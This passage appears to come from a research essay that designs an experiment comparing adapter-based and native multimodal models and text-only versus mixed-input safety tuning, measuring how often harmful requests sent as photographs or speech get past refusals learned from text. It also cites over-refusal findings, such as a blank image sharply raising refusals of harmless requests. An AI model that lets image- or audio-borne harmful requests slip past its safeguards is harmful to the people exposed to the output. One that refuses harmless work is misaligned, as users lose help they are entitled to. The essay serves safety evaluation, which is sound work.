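| Developer | Large companies often put filters around their models, while academic models like LLaVA have none | Native models look more even on inputs that the filters can read |
| Training data | Practice at reading images helps a model recognize harmful requests, but also helps it answer them | Either way |
| Size | Larger models often treat inputs more evenly, and many native models are large | Native models look more even |
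| Safety tuning | Some developers include harmful pictures and speech, and others don't | Whichever group had the broader tuning looks more even |
| Release date | Newer models have had more safety work, but some also refuse outright less often | Native models look more even, with lower refusal rates |
| Reasoning before answering | Thinking versions sometimes refuse fewer pictures | Whichever group has more of them looks less even |

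The evidence on model size is mixed. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL made more consistent moral judgments across text and pictures than the 8-billion one. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the gap between typed requests and wordless pictures was 29.3 points for the smallest Qwen3-VL and 9.1 for the largest, but it was almost the same for the two sizes of InternVL3.5. As for release date, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that updated GPT and Claude models gave far fewer stock refusals than their predecessors, so a newer model's lower refusal rate may reflect a change in how it declines.

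Hosted and open models differ in even more ways. Zhang and colleagues count six, from pretraining to the software that runs the model. To remove some of these differences, they tested the same model, Gemma 3 12B, through a commercial host and on their own servers. Refusal rates differed by at most 3 percentage points, so hosting mattered little for that model. Hosting matters more when the provider screens requests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a provider's classifier stopped 18.6% of one set of harmful prompts sent to Claude Opus 5.

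Averaging over more released models wouldn't help much. For the six models that Li and colleagues call adapted, the gaps on wordless pictures range from 7.8 to 35.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 12.5. If native models vary as much, the number of models needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12.5² / 10² ≈ 25

Li and colleagues had four models in their native group, two of them versions of the same model. Even 25 models wouldn't isolate the effect of design if other differences between the groups mostly favored one of them, because averaging removes random variation but not a shared bias.

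### Training comparable models from scratch

The alternative is to train the models for the purpose. Shukor and colleagues showed that this is feasible by training 457 models, including early-fusion, late-fusion and sparse ones (which use only part of the network for each token). The models had between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters. The early- and late-fusion models started from random weights, used the same data mixture and had comparable computing budgets. For early fusion, the researchers estimated the computation as 6 × parameters × tokens. For late fusion, they added the encoder's own computation:

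C = 6 × (encoder parameters × image tokens + backbone parameters × all tokens)

The researchers then measured how well each model predicted held-out text, captions and mixed documents. As computation C grew, the prediction error, or loss L, fell at almost the same rate for both designs: L ∝ C^−0.0492 for early fusion and L ∝ C^−0.0494 for late fusion. Early fusion had a slight advantage at small sizes. After fine-tuning on questions about pictures, a 1.5-billion-parameter early-fusion model averaged 47.6% and its late-fusion counterpart 46.8%. The study shows that a matched comparison is possible, but it measured capability and not safety, so it doesn't show how either design affects refusals.

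An adapter-based model is harder to match because it starts with an extensively trained text model. Shukor and colleagues compared native training with starting from a text model. The native model caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but they estimate that it might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and mixed documents. *NaViL* (2025) also found that starting from a text model made training faster and usually gave better results. Equal amounts of image training would therefore favor the adapter-based model.

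Brown and colleagues deal with this by comparing models at equal "lifetime compute", the sum over every training stage:

C_lifetime = C_text + C_encoder + C_multimodal

Brown and colleagues trained encoders and backbones themselves on the same data, with backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. They disagree with Shukor and colleagues about how models with and without encoders compare in capability. In one comparison, a model with an encoder trained from scratch scored 44.4% on questions about pictures, and a model without an encoder scored 39.0%. Their scores on plain text were close, at 49.7% with the encoder and 50.7% without. Brown and colleagues suggest that the earlier study may have set the encoder's learning rate too low, and that averaging text and picture losses hid the difference. Their results are probably the better guide for a safety test, because they tested picture understanding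 directly on 16 benchmarks.

Other experiments isolate the effect of when images enter training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept total training at one trillion tokens and varied the initial text-only phase from 0 to 800 billion tokens. The longer the text-only phase, the worse the models did on most kinds of questions about images. In related runs with the same amount of image training, models that began with more text training also attended less to images.

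Researchers can isolate the effect of safety tuning too. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. The only intended difference was that safety training taught one to refuse and the other to give as much help as it safely could.

### A test of design and safety tuning together

A test that combines these methods would need three models, trained on the same text, pictures and speech with equal lifetime compute:

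- **Adapter-based:** a finished text model, to which the researchers attach separately trained encoders before continuing with all input types
- **Native late fusion:** encoders and a backbone that start from random weights and train together
- **Native early fusion:** one network with only a light projection for pictures and sound

Comparing the adapter-based model with the native late-fusion one measures the effect of attaching trained encoders to a finished text model. Comparing the two native models measures the effect of having separate encoders at all.

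The researchers would then make two copies of each model. One copy would get text-only safety tuning, in which every harmful request is typed. The other would get mixed-input tuning, with the same harmful requests spread across typed text, rendered text, photographs and speech. Both tuning sets would contain the same number of refusals and the same harmless examples of every input type.

The harmless examples need to be chosen carefully, because training on pictures can change a model's safety even when the training data contains no refusals. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned adapter-based models on neutral questions about 700 threatening pictures, with no safety labels, and the models gave unsafe responses less often. If only the mixed-input copy were trained on threatening pictures, researchers couldn't tell whether its refusal examples or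 the pictures themselves had caused any difference in safety.

The test would pair each new harmful intent with a similar harmless request and present both in all four forms. Three designs, two kinds of tuning and four inputs give 24 refusal rates for harmful requests and 24 for harmless ones. The question typed beside a photograph must be neutral, because *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which safety learned from text covered harmful pictures only when the typed instructions also revealed the harm.

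As a further control, some typed requests should come with a blank image or a silent recording. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of harmless but sensitive requests from 12% to 63%. The blank image should be the same size as the photographs, since Qwen3-VL-8B refused 73% of such requests with a small blank image and 86% with a large one. *RedVox* (2026) found that adding silence or noise to a typed harmful request increased harmful responses by up to 20% in Mistral's Voxtral.

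In this test, every design gets its safety tuning last. But a developer may instead attach an encoder to a text model that already refuses harmful requests, and the later training can damage those refusals. To measure that damage, the researchers could safety-tune another copy of the text model before attaching the encoders, and not again afterward.

### Calculating the effect of design

The estimate is a difference in differences. It takes the cross-modal safety gap of the adapter-based model and subtracts that of a native one:

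design effect = (T_A − P_A) − (T_N − P_N)

T is the refusal rate on typed requests and P is the rate on photographs. A is the adapter-based model and N is the native one. A positive result means the adapter-based model has the larger gap. If one model is stricter by the same amount on both inputs, the extra strictness cancels out.

Suppose the three models give these results after text-only tuning:

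| Hypothetical model | Harmful, typed | Harmful, photograph | Gap | Harmless, typed | Harmless, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter-based | 92% | 60% | 32 | 4% | 6% |
| Native late fusion | 91% | 66% | 25 | 4% | 8% |
| Native early fusion | 90% | 70% | 20 | 4% | 14% |

The design effect between the first and last models is 12 points (32 − 20). Attaching encoders to a finished text model accounts for 7 of these points (32 − 25), and having encoders at all accounts for the other 5 (25 − 20).

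Subtracting each model's refusal rate on harmless requests from its rate on harmful ones changes this result. The gaps become 34, 29 and 30 points. The difference between the first and last models shrinks from 12 points to 4, and the contribution of having encoders falls from 5 points to −1. Most of the early-fusion model's apparent advantage came from refusing photographs more often, whatever they showed.

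Now suppose that after mixed-input tuning the adapter-based model refuses 93% of typed requests and 88% of photographs, and the early-fusion model refuses 91% and 87%. Tuning has then narrowed the adapter-based model's gap by 27 points, to 5, and the early-fusion model's by 16, to 4. The design effect, before any correction for harmless refusals, falls from 12 points to 1. In that case, design would matter mainly when a developer left images out of the safety tuning.

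Including harmless requests as controls is especially important after mixed-input tuning. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which tuning on VLGuard, the dataset of harmful pictures and refusals, raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on harmless requests from 21% to 95%.

If the results were independent, the 12-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 7 points with 500 intents and 3 points with about 2,600. Testing the same intents in every form should narrow the margin, but differences between training runs would widen it, so the researchers should repeat at least the safety tuning several times.

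### What each explanation predicts

The attachment and coverage explanations are mainly about the gap, while the integration explanation is mainly about the refusal rate, including the rate on typed requests. The table shows a simple form of each explanation's prediction.

| Design and tuning | Attachment | Text-centred safety tuning | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter-based, text-only | Large gap | Large gap | High refusal rate on typed requests |
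| Native late fusion, text-only | Smaller gap, if joint training brings the inputs closer | Large gap | Lower refusal rate on typed requests |
| Native early fusion, text-only | Little or no gap | Large gap | Lowest refusal rate on typed requests |
| Adapter-based, mixed | Reduced gap that doesn't disappear | Little or no gap | High refusal rate on all inputs |
| Native late fusion, mixed | Small gap | Little or no gap | Lower refusal rate on all inputs |
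| Native early fusion, mixed | Little or no gap | Little or no gap | Lowest refusal rate on all inputs |
| Result that would count most against it | After text-only tuning, the early-fusion model's gap is as large as the adapter-based model's | After text-only tuning, the early-fusion model refuses all inputs about equally, without over-refusing | After the same tuning, the early-fusion model refuses as reliably as the adapter-based one |

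The early-fusion model with text-only tuning is the most informative case, because the attachment and coverage explanations disagree most sharply about it.

A low refusal rate in the native models would support the integration explanation only if their general ability with text were intact. Matched training can probably keep it intact. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* that models trained on 250 billion text tokens had broadly similar text ability whether or not they also trained on images.

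### The parts that researchers have already run

Balaji and colleagues came closest to running the safety half of this test in 2026, when they applied text-only and picture-only unlearning to three adapter-based models. When they repeated the picture-only unlearning on only the parts of LLaVA that most affected transfer between inputs, its harmful answers to the 72 typed requests fell from 10 to 1, about as few as the best of the other models gave. Changing how they applied the tuning therefore made about as much difference as switching to a model with a different connector, which also changed the rest of the model. They did not test a native model, mixed-input tuning or speech.

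Brown and colleagues ran much of the design half of this comparison but did not measure safety. They trained close counterparts of all three designs for text and pictures, including a text model to which they later attached a pretrained encoder. That model received the equivalent of 1.33 trillion tokens of training, excluding its encoder's pretraining, while the models trained from scratch received at most 1.11 trillion, so an exact match would need further runs. Adding the two kinds of safety tuning to such models would take little compute compared with pretraining. Including speech would take more, because neither Brown and colleagues nor Shukor and colleagues trained their models on sound.

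### What could still mislead

Models with matched training may still differ in how well they read images. In Brown and colleagues' comparison, the encoder-free model scored 25.2% on charts and text in images, while the model with an encoder scored 38.2%. If the model that reads images less well gave confused but harmless answers, its gap would look larger but its unsafe rate would look better. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) attributes some higher unsafe rates in languages with more training data partly to models reading images better in those languages.

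The researchers could ask each model what every picture or recording requests and compare refusals only on those that all the models understand, though this would leave out the hardest cases. They could also train the encoder-free model for longer. Brown and colleagues estimate that it needs about three times the computation to match the model with an encoder on picture questions, but the models would then no longer have equal training. Reporting results both ways would show how much of the design effect comes from reading ability.

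A model that rarely refuses typed requests can't show a large safety gap. Emu3 refused only 2.1% of typed requests in Uni-SafeBench, so its refusal rate could drop by at most 2.1 points on matched requests that used pictures. The researchers could tune every model until it refuses at least 90% of typed requests, but this would hide the effect that the integration explanation predicts. They should also record how many safety examples each model needed to reach that rate.

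Percentage points can mislead even at moderate rates. A fall from 95% to 85% and one from 60% to 50% are both 10 points, but the odds of refusal fall by a factor of 3.4 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If the models' refusal rates for typed input differ a lot, a design effect could show up in percentage points but not in odds, or the reverse.

The judge must also recognize partial compliance, where a model apologizes and then gives some of the harmful steps. To detect refusals written by the model, *UniSAFE* looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the first 20 characters of an answer. *UniSAFE* checked its phrase list by hand, but on other models such a rule could count partial compliance as refusal and miss refusals that come later in an answer. Models trained to help as far as they safely can are harder to judge, because many of their safe answers contain no refusal.

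Errors that affect every model and input equally cancel out in the difference in differences. But if the judge wrongly counted 10% of the adapter-based model's answers to photographs as refusals and made no other mistakes, the estimated design effect would be 10 points too low, and the 12-point effect in the example would appear as 2 points. People should therefore check a sample of answers from every combination of design, tuning and input, without knowing which model wrote them.
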